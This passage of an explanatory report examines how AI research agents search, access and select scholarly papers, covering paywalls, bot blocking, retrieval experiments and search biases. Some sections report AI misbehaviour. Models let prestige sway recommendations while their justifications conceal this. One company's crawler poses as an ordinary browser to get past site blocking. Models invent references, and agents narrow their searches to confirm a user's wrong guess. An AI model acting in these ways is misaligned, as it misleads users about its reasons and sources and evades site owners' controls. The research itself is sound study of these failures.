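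Wiley publishes 61 percent of the articles in the set, so a Manchester login that covers Wiley was unusually useful. The researchers tested general-purpose tools rather than specialized literature search products.

Full access does not ensure that a tool uses the articles well. When the three tools had all the PDFs, each identified the 18 articles that discuss the plume in depth. But Codex and NotebookLM also classified more than three quarters of the articles that mention it only in passing as in-depth, and Claude Code did the same with 40 percent of them. In its synthesis, Codex cited only 13 of the 18 important articles. Claude Code cited all 18, but it cited 79 of the 102 articles overall. Two experts who did not know which tool had written which synthesis found the texts largely accurate but short on insight. All three tools also overstated the agreement in the literature.

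### Learning about closed papers from open ones

*Rethinking the AI Scientist* estimates that a system restricted to open-access papers may miss about half of the relevant literature, depending on the field. Hook's figures suggest that this estimate is about right for recent work but too low for older work. Thirty percent of all articles published since 1945 are open access.

An agent may still learn about a closed paper from an open one that cites it. Hook calculated how often this is possible, generously assuming that a single open citation is enough to learn a paper's main result. On that assumption, an agent could learn about 44 percent of subscription articles this way. If open articles are also counted, it could know something about 79 percent of the articles from 2020.

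Among subscription articles that gained an open citation, the median wait for the first one fell from thirteen years for articles from 1990 to one year for those from 2020. The wait fell because more of the citing papers are now open, not because researchers started citing faster.

The agent learns much less this way than it would from the paper itself. Hook examined open papers that cite a well-known physics experiment from 2000, the first to make a material with two unusual electromagnetic properties at once. A reader could learn from the early citations what the team had built and that others disputed how to interpret it, but not the material's operating frequencies or exact geometry. Two later papers credited the experiment with a result that its authors reported separately in 2001. A meta-analysis needs the numbers from each study, so second-hand descriptions would rarely be enough,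 and they can't help with the 41 percent of subscription articles that nobody has cited.

Limited access to papers also limits what research agents can call new. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of coding agents choose and work on problems in several areas of theory. The agents took their problems and techniques from the papers they had collected, so they used nothing from papers they could not reach. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that a claim of novelty, including their own, means only that nobody found the result in the literature they could reach.

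### How many scholarly sites block AI agents

Scholarly websites block AI bots more often than most sites do. For *The Current State of Data Scraping on the Web* (2025), ImmuniWeb tested 1,807 websites for technical barriers such as firewalls and refusals of requests from known AI bots. It found blocking on 25 of 34 leading journal sites (74 percent) and 27 of 37 research databases (73 percent), compared with 36 percent of university sites. The lists of journals and databases are short, and ImmuniWeb sells security services. The tests also covered bots in general, including those that collect training data, so they don't show how many sites would block an agent opening one paper for a user.

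Many sites also use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors may read, though compliance is voluntary. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that about 6 percent of websites in general used this file to exclude the programs that ChatGPT and Claude use to open pages for a user. Among ImmuniWeb's 34 journal sites, at least 7 excluded a Claude bot by name and 8 excluded GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI.

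A site's robots.txt rules can affect one agent and not another. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, set up their own websites and recorded how several AI companies' search tools visited them in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's tool checked robots.txt before opening pages, but OpenAI's and xAI's never requested the file. A journal that relies on robots.txt may therefore keep out Claude but not ChatGPT or Grok.

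Firewalls can block an agent without its cooperation, but only if they recognize it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools identified themselves, while xAI's presented itself as an ordinary web browser and sent its requests from more than a thousand networks. Agents that identify themselves and follow the rules are the easiest to exclude, so they may end up with the fewest sources to search.

An agent can also miss a paper on a site that allows it access. Chen and colleagues found that none of the services they tested could read text that appears only after a page runs JavaScript, and that xAI's tool read only the first half megabyte of a page. When a site returned a temporary server error, OpenAI's tool retried, but Anthropic's did not. The services also store failed attempts, so a page can be missing from answers for some time after the site recovers.

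### Why publishers and repositories block bots

Many sites block bots because the traffic overloads their servers. Shearer and Walk (2025), in *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*, surveyed members of COAR, an association of the open archives where universities store papers and theses. According to Amell's (2025) summary, more than 90 percent of the 66 repositories that replied had trouble with aggressive bots, often several times a week, and their sites slowed down or went offline. Repositories with problems were probably more likely to reply, so the share among all members may be lower.

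Lloyd (2026), in *Love, Death & Robots*, analyzed 50 million requests to about 30 scholarly publishers and found that 36 percent came from bots. Many of the publishers had already filtered their traffic, so the share before filtering must have been higher. At the University of Michigan's open repository, bots made about three quarters of the requests.

Lloyd, whose company manages access for publishers, says that common blocking services offer few settings between too weak and too strict. The strict settings also block welcome bots and even people reading through a university library, because many of them seem to come from a single address. A host of open-access journals in Brazil replied to Lloyd that traffic peaks had forced drastic restrictions there too, which made the journals less visible.

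Blocking can reduce what search tools find, even if they never visit the site. COAR (2025) warned that repositories that block machines also shut out the indexing services that collect their records. If an index can no longer collect a repository's new theses and reports, agents that rely on that index won't find them there.

Publishers also have commercial reasons to block AI crawlers. A search engine normally sends readers to the pages it copies, but AI companies send far fewer. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites. Google's crawler read about 14 pages for every visitor it sent, while OpenAI's read 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Publishers that block AI companies can also sell them access, and this may be one reason abstracts have been removed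 from open indexes.

### Licensed access and different sampling frames

Wiley began selling such access through its AI Gateway in October 2025. The gateway serves Claude, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Amazon's AWS Marketplace, according to Wiley's announcement, *Wiley Launches Interoperable Platform to Power Scientific Discovery*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Sage and the American Society for Microbiology would add their journals.

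Anthropic's *Using the Scholar Gateway Connector in Claude* explains that Claude receives the most relevant passages from a collection of more than 3 million articles. These passages can include findings in the body of a paper that a search of abstracts would miss. But a tool that returns the most relevant passages is not designed to list every article containing a phrase, so it may not provide everything a full library login does.

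A license with one publisher also skews the results toward that publisher. If a connector had given Claude Code the same 53 Wiley articles on the Spanish plume as the library login did, but nothing from other publishers, its total would have risen from 15 to 56 articles, 95 percent of them from Wiley. Wiley's true share of the set is 61 percent. The skew may bias a conclusion very little when several publishers cover the same subject.

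Library logins also differ in what they give access to. The University of Delaware canceled its Elsevier package in 2021 and its Wiley package from January 2026, according to its library's *Wiley Journal Access*. Members keep access to Wiley articles published through 2025, so a Delaware login should still open the Wiley articles on the Spanish plume, the latest of which is from 2023. Members have to request newer articles individually through interlibrary loan or a delivery service, and an agent that only follows links would probably miss them.

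## Experiments on how agents rank and choose papers

An agent with a library login can still miss a paper because the search tool ranks it 300th, or because the agent sees it in a list and doesn't choose it. Researchers can study these failures by giving the agent a fixed collection of papers, all of them available to it. The agent can then miss a paper only because of the queries it wrote, how the search tool ranked the results, or which results it chose.

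### A test based on what helped past projects

In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled 190,896 papers, nearly all in computer science, and tested whether search tools could find the ones that had helped particular research projects. The answers came from 184 researchers who had led 207 such projects and published the results in 2025 or 2026. For each project, the researcher checked and corrected a short description that set out the problem as it looked before the team solved it and ended in a question. The researcher did the same for several narrower questions, each about one line of earlier work. This produced 207 core questions and 687 narrower ones.

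The researchers then went through lists of candidate papers, marked each one whose ideas had advanced the project or could have if they had known about it, and explained why. A core question had about three such papers on average, and a narrower question about six. The search tools received only the question and could not return anything newer than the project's own paper. Their score was recall among the first 20 results.

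Unlike a systematic review, this test is about finding useful ideas, which can come from almost anywhere. About half of the marked papers came from outside the project's own subject area. For example, one project aimed to explain classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes the output of image generators match the request more closely. The project's author credited a 2018 paper on contrastive principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns that are stronger in one dataset than in another. Nothing in the original question pointed to that method, and the author looked for it only after working out that guidance depends on the difference between two covariance matrices, which the 2018 method also analyzes.

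### Agents compared with a single search

Kim and colleagues compared agents against retrievers, programs that rank the whole collection against a query once. The best retrievers were embedding models, and two of the agents searched with one of them, Gemini Embedding 2. The first agent, which used GPT-4.1, searched for the question as written, ran up to five more rounds of searches, and then scored each paper it had found from 0 to 10. The second used o3, split the question into parts and could run up to 20 searches. A third agent had no retriever and searched the titles and abstracts for exact words and patterns.

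| Search method | Core questions | Narrower questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, a keyword ranking | 23% | 26% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 37% | 51% | 48% |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 38% | 46% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 agent with Gemini Embedding 2 | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| o3 deep research agent with Gemini Embedding 2 | 33% | 38% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 agent with exact-word search | 6% | 9% | 8% |

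The last column is an average weighted by the number of questions. The best of these agents, GPT-4.1, scored 42 percent, about as well as a single search with its own retriever, which scored 44 percent. Kim and colleagues highlight the agent's gap with the best retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which scored 48 percent but which the agents did not use.

The way the researchers collected candidates also favored Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Candidates came from the project's reference list and from searches with BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so a useful paper that the project had not cited and that neither program ranked highly had little chance of being marked. Qwen3-Embedding-8B leads Gemini Embedding 2 only on the narrower questions, where 44 percent of the marked papers were uncited. On the core questions, where nearly all were cited, the two are level. The 48 percent is therefore probably a little too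 high, and recall against every useful paper in the collection would be lower for all the methods.

### Why more queries to the same retriever add little

The GPT-4.1 agent's searches returned only 46 percent of the marked papers. Across the agents, the first query, which was the question as written, returned about two thirds of the marked papers that an agent found. If that share holds for the GPT-4.1 agent, its first query returned about 31 percent of all the marked papers.

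The agent ran about six searches per question. If each search had found a random 31 percent of the marked papers, independently of the others, six searches together would have found 1 − 0.69⁶, or 89 percent. They found barely half of that because they were far from independent.

An embedding retriever represents each text as a list of numbers and returns the papers whose numbers are closest to the query's. The agent writes its later queries from the same question and the papers that the first query returned, so its queries tend to be close to each other. Suppose the question lies at (0.8, 0.6) and two rewordings lie at (0.7, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.4). If the retriever scores papers by dot product, a paper on the same topic at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, 0.98 and 0.86 against the three queries, while a paper from another field at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0.00, 0.14 and −0.22. The second paper ranks below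 the first for every query, and it would also rank below thousands of papers similar to the first. The agent needs a query about that other field to find it.

Kim and colleagues found that even within a topic, the papers marked as helpful were no more similar to the question than the related papers the researchers had rejected. This was true whether similarity was measured by shared words or by embeddings.

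They also tested rewording directly, on 50 questions of each type. GPT-4.1 wrote the new queries and Gemini Embedding 2 ran the searches. Adding a sentence of more specific terms raised recall on core questions from 40 to 44 percent but lowered it on narrower questions from 42 to 37 percent. Combining the results of up to five expanded versions lowered recall slightly on both. With so few questions, differences this small could be due to chance. In a third method, GPT-4.1 imagined abstracts of papers that might have inspired the project, and the retriever looked for real papers like them. Recall fell to between 18 and 23 percent, probably because the model imagined the wrong papers.

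A later query can still help when it contains a new idea. One question was about ways to speed up diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. The o3 agent's second query was about models that generate low frequencies first, and it found a marked paper that the retriever had ranked below 100th for the original question. On another question, about how AI agents can use past experience, later queries made the search worse. The retriever's first 30 results included three of the four marked papers, but the GPT-4.1 agent's search tool showed it only the first ten. The agent's later queries drifted toward general work on transfer learning, and it never saw any of the four papers.

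### Papers the agent never saw and papers it rejected

A paper can be missing from an agent's final list because the agent never saw it or because the agent ranked it too low. The GPT-4.1 agent missed marked papers much more often because it never saw them. It saw 46 percent of the marked papers and put 41 percent in its final 20, so it kept about nine tenths of those it saw. The o3 agent lost more in ranking. It also saw roughly half of the marked papers, but only 36 percent reached its final 20. On one question about reasoning in language models, its first search returned two marked papers, in first and fifth place, but it left both out of its final ranking.

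The search tool returned only ten papers at a time, which was part of the problem. The first 100 results from Gemini Embedding 2 contained 70 percent of the marked papers. Longer lists would therefore show the agent many more of these papers, but it would also have to sort through more unhelpful ones. Kim and colleagues tested this by having models rank the retriever's first 20, 40, 80 or 160 results and measuring how many marked papers reached the top five. For core questions, going from 20 to 160 candidates raised Claude Fable 5.1's recall from 31 to 37 percent. GPT-4.1's recall hardly changed, going from 27 to 28 percent. Longer lists seem to help only models that are good at judging the papers in them.

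Another version of this test separates the supply of papers from the model's ability to recognize them. Kim and colleagues replaced some of the unhelpful papers in the list with the marked papers that the retriever had missed. They kept the model, the instructions and the list length of 20 papers the same.

| Marked papers ranked in the top five | Core, original list | Core, missing papers added | Narrower, original list | Narrower, missing papers added |
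|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 38% | 18% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 33% | 51% | 20% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31% | 60% | 22% | 40% |

Fable's recall nearly doubled, so the retriever had been missing papers that Fable could recognize. Some of the gain was inevitable because the new lists contained more correct answers. With all the marked papers among the 20, choosing five at random would find 25 percent of them. GPT-4.1's 26 percent on narrower questions is no better than chance, while Fable's 60 and 40 percent are well above it. A better retriever would therefore help a strong model much more than a weak one.

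Letting the GPT-4.1 agent open introductions, methods sections or whole papers changed its recall by at most 4 percentage points compared with reading abstracts alone. Information about what to look for helped more. An agent using Gemini 3.7 Flash found 39 percent of the marked papers for core questions from the question alone, 50 percent when it also had the finished paper's title and abstract, and 74 percent with the finished paper's reference list. A user starting a project has no finished paper to draw on, but may get some of the same benefit by describing a likely solution in the prompt.

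### The results for Claude Fable 5.1

Kim and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 and o3, which are old models, because their training data end in June 2024, before any of the projects' papers appeared. They also ran all three kinds of agent with Claude Fable 5.1.

| Claude Fable 5.1 agent | Core questions | Narrower questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Gemini Embedding 2 | 51% | 49% | 49% |
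| Deep research with Gemini Embedding 2 | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Exact-word search | 52% | 48% | 49% |

These figures may be too high. Fable's training data run to June 2026, later than all but 6 of the 207 papers, so it may have learned what those papers cited. Its large gains were on core questions, where about 95 percent of the marked papers appear in the project's reference list. On narrower questions, where only 56 percent of the marked papers appear there, it scored no higher than Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A model that had memorized the reference lists would produce this pattern.

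Results for GPT-5.6 Sol provide some evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. Its training data end in February 2026, so Kim and colleagues could compare 23 projects published before that date with 23 published after it. On core questions, it beat the retriever by 7 percentage points for the earlier group and 6 for the later one. It may have seen the earlier papers in training, but this gave it no visible advantage. The groups are small, however, and the researchers could not make the same comparison for Fable because its training data end partway through the later group.

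Fable reached a recall of 49 percent with exact-word searches, the same as with an embedding retriever, while GPT-4.1 reached only 8 percent with the same method. A model that already knows a field's terms and titles can apparently search for them directly and find papers the retriever would miss. Fable still missed about half of the marked papers with all three methods, so similarity ranking can't be the only reason papers are missed.

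Probably no one could get a perfect score. The researchers made their judgments after the project had succeeded, when it was easier to see which ideas mattered. When Kim and colleagues compared labels from several authors of one paper, the coauthors had marked only 43 to 60 percent of the papers that the first author marked. The results also come entirely from computer science. They are weak evidence of the share of trials an agent would miss in a medical review, where the question names the treatment and the patients, and similarity is a much better guide to relevance.

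### Recall against experts' reference lists

*TaxoBench* tests finished products on the open web instead of a fixed collection. Seven deep research agents received the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of language-model research and had to find the papers categorized in those surveys, about 53 per survey.

The 20.9 percent recall mentioned earlier for the best agent, OpenAI's o3, may be a lucky result. Over three repeated runs, o3 averaged 17.76 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The other six agents also averaged slightly less over three runs than in the main results, but their order stayed broadly the same.

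Each agent used its own search tools, so the score combines every loss from indexing to the final list and doesn't identify the step responsible. One detail suggests that agents follow up poorly on what they find. In 119 cases, an agent returned the survey that supplied the correct answers, and Qwen's agent accounted for 77 of these. The survey's reference list would have given it most of the answers, yet Qwen's agent found only 4.35 percent of the papers. It evidently listed the survey without working through its references.

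### Swapping the signs of prestige

An agent's choice of papers may depend on more than their content. Search results usually show the journal or conference, the authors and the number of citations next to the title. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these details affect which paper a model recommends.

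The researchers wrote 250 questions on 25 topics in computer science and paired each with ten papers. A model saw each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and citation count, along with its authors' affiliations and h-indexes, and had to recommend one paper. An author with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. The researchers then swapped the signs of prestige between high-ranking and low-ranking papers and repeated the question. In one list, they swapped these details between a paper with 767 citations from a leading conference and one with 60 from a minor venue. They kept the titles, the abstracts and the order of the ten papers the same, since order can also affect a model's choice.

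In a separate test, the researchers gave papers from the middle tier prestigious venues, prestigious affiliations and inflated citation counts, and left the high-ranking and low-ranking papers unchanged.

| Model | Recommendation changed after the swap | Changed after the boost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 33.2% | 14.0% |
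| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| Mistral (7B) | 49.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| All eight | 39.2% | 21.7% |

The first three are frontier models, and the other five are small models that run on a user's own computer. The swap changed the frontier models' recommendations less often, but still about a quarter of the time.

Not all of these changes are effects of prestige. The models ran on default settings, which include some randomness, and Jinadu and colleagues do not report how often a model's answer changed when it was given the same list twice. The boost test roughly limits how much randomness could explain. Random changes should be about equally common in both tests, so their rate can't be much higher than the total rate of change after the boost. Subtracting the boost column from the swap column leaves 10 to 13 percentage points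 for the frontier models and 17.5 for all eight. This is a cautious estimate of the swap's effect, because some of the changes after the boost were presumably real effects too.

The direction of the changes is less clear. With the original details, the models gave 52 percent of their recommendations to top-tier papers, which made up 30 percent of the candidates. After the swap, the same papers got 32.5 percent, so losing their prestige clearly made the models recommend them less. Yet only 40.9 percent of the changed recommendations moved to a paper that now looked more prestigious than the previous choice, compared with 68.2 percent after the boost. The frontier models, however, chose boosted papers slightly less often than chance. For these models, the evidence that prestige affects the choice is stronger than the evidence that they reliably prefer the more prestigious paper.

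In a pilot study, three of the small models chose among ten entries that had the same title and abstract but differed in five other details. Venue had the most influence on their choices, followed by the authors' h-indexes and then citations, while affiliation had almost none. All five details together explained only a small part of the choices. The researchers did not repeat the pilot with frontier models, so the order may be different for those.

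One could defend some use of prestige, because a model that has only an abstract can't check the methods, and publication at a selective conference is weak evidence that someone has. Jinadu and colleagues count it as bias because the user asked for the most relevant paper and the model didn't disclose that it was using other criteria. In a systematic review, choosing papers by prestige would be an error, because the inclusion criteria don't mention venue, and it could also bias the conclusion. In the stroke trials described earlier, positive results attracted several times as many citations as neutral or negative ones, so an agent that prefers highly cited papers would overestimate the treatment's effectiveness.

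The experiment tests only the last choice in a search, and its limit of one recommended paper is unusually strict. An agent that reads ten results will read a paper whether it ranks first or second. The effect should matter more when an agent selects a few papers from hundreds. The frontier models also answered without extended reasoning, and using it might have made them more resistant to the effect.

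Asking a second model may not correct the problem. Any two of the three frontier models recommended the same paper in 61 to 63 percent of cases, compared with about 10 percent if they had chosen at random. Some of that agreement must reflect real differences in relevance. *TaxoBench* found that models also agreed with each other when sorting a fixed set of papers into categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, different models' groupings scored 46, while those of two people working independently scored 23.

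### Stated reasons and actual choices

Jinadu and colleagues also asked the models to justify each recommendation and tried two instructions to ignore prestige. The mild version listed fame, institutions, h-indexes and citation counts as things to disregard. The strong version added venues to the list and required the model to judge only the abstract.

| Instruction | Justifications that mention prestige | Recommendation changed after the swap |
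|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The 39.2 percent quoted above is an average over all three rows. Without any instruction, the models changed 44.2 percent of their recommendations.

The strong instruction reduced mentions of prestige by about three quarters but reduced changed recommendations by only 29 percent. Some of that gap is an artifact, because no instruction can remove random changes, and because the strong instruction also told the models to base their justification only on the research content, which almost guaranteed a drop in mentions. But even if every change after the boost had been random (about 22 percent without an instruction and 21 percent with the strong one), the remaining effect of the swap would have fallen from 22 to 10 percent, a drop of a little over half and still well short of the drop in mentions.

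The mild instruction seems to have backfired on the three frontier models. The share of their recommendations that changed rose by 2 to 5 percentage points, an increase that is statistically significant for the three together but not for any one of them. The instruction may have done so little partly because it did not mention venue, which had the most influence in the pilot.

The justifications also did not reliably show which model was most affected. GPT-5.4 mentioned prestige in 8 percent of its justifications and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 17.5 percent, although the swap changed their recommendations about equally often. When models mentioned prestige, they usually referred to citations or impact, and fewer than 3 percent of the mentions concerned venue. Someone who reads an agent's reasons for including a paper would therefore miss much of this influence. A more reliable check is to hide the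 venue, authors and citation counts and see whether the agent makes the same choices.

### References recalled from memory

A model's preferences also appear when it lists papers from memory. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without search tools for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language-related AI. The models produced 69,557 references, and Naser matched 40,529 of them to real papers in Crossref, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar.

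The real papers were mostly open access and highly cited. Depending on the model, 77.3 to 91.8 percent were open access, while Naser gives 50 to 55 percent as typical of published research. The median citation count ranged from 359 to about 1,130, while Naser puts the median for these fields at 50 to 100.

The gap in citations is partly a result of the prompts, which asked for papers that were "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational," so a model that listed famous papers was following instructions. Naser also took the typical values as given instead of measuring them on papers of the same age and subject. This is less of a problem for the open-access comparison, because the real references were about 12 years old on average, and Hook's figures suggest that the usual open-access share for articles of that age is, if anything, lower than the value Naser used. Hook uses a stricter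 definition of open access, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Of the ten models Naser tested, those that invented the fewest references had the strongest preference for open-access, highly cited papers. GPT-5-mini invented or garbled 11 percent of its references, the lowest share. Of its real references, 91.8 percent were open access, and the median citation count was 1,036. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 57 percent of its references wrong. Of its real ones, 77.3 percent were open access, and the median citation count was 362. Models probably learn a paper's details best when its text is freely available and many other documents mention it. Most of the models tested were small or older, so the exact figures may not hold for the best current ones.

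Naser's audit measures what a model recalls from memory, not which papers an agent finds when it queries an index. Memory could still influence a search, because a model draws on what it knows when it writes queries. If Fable's exact-word searches succeeded because it remembered titles and terms, they would work best for the papers it remembers best. Subscription papers could then be at a disadvantage both because the agent is less likely to think of them and because it can't open them.

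Naser suggests filtering out invented references by keeping only those that several models name independently. Of the titles that only one model named, 16.5 percent matched a real paper, compared with 95.6 percent of those that three or more models named. But the papers that several models name are likely to be the best known, so the filter would probably strengthen the preference for famous papers.

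## How early results steer the rest of a search

Most search agents search adaptively, so what they find at one step influences what they do next. Suppose the first paper an agent reads on telephone therapy for insomnia reports a large benefit. The agent may then write queries that resemble that paper, open results that seem to agree with it and stop after finding a few more. Even if the index holds every paper on the question and the agent can open all of them, the ones it reads are not a random sample.

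### How a first guess affects the queries

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models on small collections of fictional documents, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. Some questions asked who had written a certain work. Three records from the time the work was written named the right author, and three later ones named someone else. In some runs, the user suggested the wrong name and asked the agent to check it.

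The suggestion changed what GPT-5.6 Luna searched for. The wrong name appeared in 79 percent of its queries, compared with 14 percent when the user suggested no one. Its results included at least one document naming the right author in only 21 percent of runs, down from 76 percent, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 42 points in much the same way. The search tool matched keywords, so any query containing a name favored documents that mentioned it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models were looking for confirmation or just repeating the user's words, but either habit would narrow what an agent reads.

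Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no detectable accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 retrieved the opposing documents about as often as before, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 22 points, so most of their errors probably arose after retrieval.

Unproductive early work can also make an agent less likely to switch to a better line of search. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten earlier search steps and measured how often they switched to the line of search that led to the answer. When the earlier steps led toward a dead end, Qwen3-Next switched in 23.5 percent of runs, compared with 87 percent when the steps were neutral. The drop was smaller for seven other models, at 4 to 17 percentage points, and one model showed no change.

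### How the order of results affects what an agent opens

In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, the first page of results had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. They changed only the order of the two documents that supported an answer. An agent could make three tool calls, enough to search once and open both.

Putting the wrong document first raised the share of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. The tenth had too many missing responses to judge. When the prompt instead contained the full text of all the evidence, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The two conditions also differ in other ways, but the results suggest that most of these models can weigh conflicting documents when given them all at once.

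Claude Opus 5 failed mostly by not opening documents that supported the right answer. When the wrong document came first, it opened a supporting document in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 runs, but it did in 43 percent of the other 142. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of the runs in which it opened a supporting document, so getting it to read more would not have been enough.

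In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) found a similar pattern with real papers. Each of their 540 questions described one arXiv paper that the agent had to identify. With keyword queries, the right paper appeared in the results for 476 questions, but the agent tried to look inside it for only 191 of those. It did so 53 percent of the time when the paper first appeared in the top five, and 21 percent when it first appeared between 51st and 200th place. Rank may not cause all of this difference, since the right paper may both rank higher and be easier to recognize when the question is easier.

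*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) changes the ranking directly by putting the right page at the top of the first results. Two agents then opened a decisive source in 36 to 46 percent of runs, compared with 8 to 32 percent when they searched unaided. The higher position helped, but the agents still did not open a decisive source in more than half of runs.

### When the agent stops

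An agent that finds a ready-made answer may stop searching before checking that answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 questions that an agent can answer only by combining several records, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and also delivered every shipment on time. The researchers then added one false document that stated a different answer outright.

With the false document in the collection, GPT-5.4 ran an average of 4.5 searches per question instead of 7.1. It retrieved a complete set of the necessary records for 16 questions instead of 45, and its accuracy fell from about 82 to 16 percent. When the researchers put all the records and the false document in the prompt, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. They designed the document to mislead, so the effect should be smaller in an ordinary literature search. Still, a confidently worded but outdated review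 article could plausibly cut a search short in the same way.

*CAVEAT* (2026) describes the same habit in agents that shop online. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the hardest tasks, the agent stopped after finding an acceptable product on the first of 88 pages. The paper argues that stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable when the first results are an unbiased sample, which ranked results rarely are.

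Agents can also continue for too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a search tool failed and returned only irrelevant text. The models whose judgments the researchers recorded called these results useless at least 97 percent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7 percent of questions. When told their step limit, the smaller models answered at that limit, whatever it was. Their stopping point therefore depended little on what they had found, and the number of searches an agent ran is weak evidence of how thorough it was.

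### How much depends on the first step

A small difference at the start of a search can lead to a different report. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) measured this by making an agent's language model more random at one step while keeping it as consistent as possible at the others. They ran each of 20 questions ten times per condition and used a search service that returns the same results for the same query.

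Two runs on the same question gave different answers 55 percent of the time when the randomness was in the first step, 40 percent when the same amount was in the second, and 35 percent when it was in the third. These figures are averages over the model's three tasks of writing queries, summarizing results and drawing conclusions. The cited sources also varied more when the randomness came earlier. The agent used a fairly small model, but the mechanism is general, because the earlier a change occurs, the more later queries it can affect.

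Zhai and colleagues reduced the variation by requiring structured notes and by drafting several sets of early queries and keeping only the queries the sets shared. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variation in answers, findings and citations fell from 0.69 to 0.47, and accuracy rose from 24 to 36 percent. In a literature review, however, this method would drop an unusual query that appeared in only one set, even if that query would have found an overlooked group of studies. Repeated runs could then agree more closely while all missing the same studies.

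### The pool and the documents read

An auditor who has only the agent's report can't tell how much the documents the agent read differ from those available to it. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the difference using a log of the search.

The method scores each document in a fixed candidate pool from −1 to 1, depending on which side of the question it supports and how strongly. The *pool average* is the plain average of all these scores, and the *opened mean* is the average for only the documents the agent read. The aim is to estimate the pool average from the log of a search in which the agent read only part of the pool.

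The pool average may differ from the true answer to the question. It gives every document the same weight, so a trial with 50 patients counts as much as one with 5,000, and it excludes documents outside the pool. Xiao and colleagues note that an auditor could set other weights in advance.

### Correcting for selection

The correction gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to read. Take a pool of two documents, one with a score of +1 and the other with −1, so the pool average is 0. The agent reads one document. It picks the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, perhaps because the first ranks higher. Over many runs, the average of what it reads is:

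0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

To correct this, the auditor divides the score by the number of documents in the pool times the probability of picking that document:

- if the agent read the first document: +1 / (2 × 0.8) = +0.625
- if it read the second: −1 / (2 × 0.2) = −2.5

Over many runs, the average is now 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × (−2.5) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is the true value. The first document turns up four times as often as the second but counts for a quarter as much each time, so the probabilities cancel out and each document contributes half of its score to the average.

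The auditor must make a similar adjustment for runs that stop early. If only half of all runs reach a second round, the auditor counts each second-round document twice.

The full method also uses a model that predicts every document's score before the search begins, from information such as its title. It starts from the average prediction and uses the documents read only to correct the model's errors:

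estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × sum of [(actual score − predicted score) / (N × p × s)]

Here N is the number of documents in the pool and K is the maximum number of rounds. The sum runs over the documents read. For each one, p is the probability that the agent would pick it at that point, and s is the probability that the search would reach that round. In the example, K and s are both 1 and the predictions are 0.

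Xiao and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average as long as the log contains the true probabilities, every document has some chance of being selected, and every round has some chance of taking place. This holds even if the model's predictions are wrong. If the model had predicted +0.5 for both documents in the example, the estimate would be 0.5 + 0.5/1.6 = 0.8125 for the first and 0.5 − 1.5/0.4 = −3.25 for the second. These still average to 0.8 × 0.8125 + 0.2 × (−3.25) = 0.

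If some documents have no chance of being selected, a worst-case interval like the one for missing studies replaces the estimate. In a simulation where only 3.6 percent of the documents were reachable, that interval would have covered about 96 percent of the scale.

### Why the correction needs shrinkage

An estimate that is right on average can be badly wrong in a single run, and an auditor normally has only one run. In the example with predictions of 0, the estimate is either 0.625 or −2.5, and the second value is impossible for an average of scores between −1 and 1. The average size of the error is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.0. The uncorrected score is always +1 or −1, so its error is also 1.0 in size, and the correction removes the bias without reducing the average size of the error.

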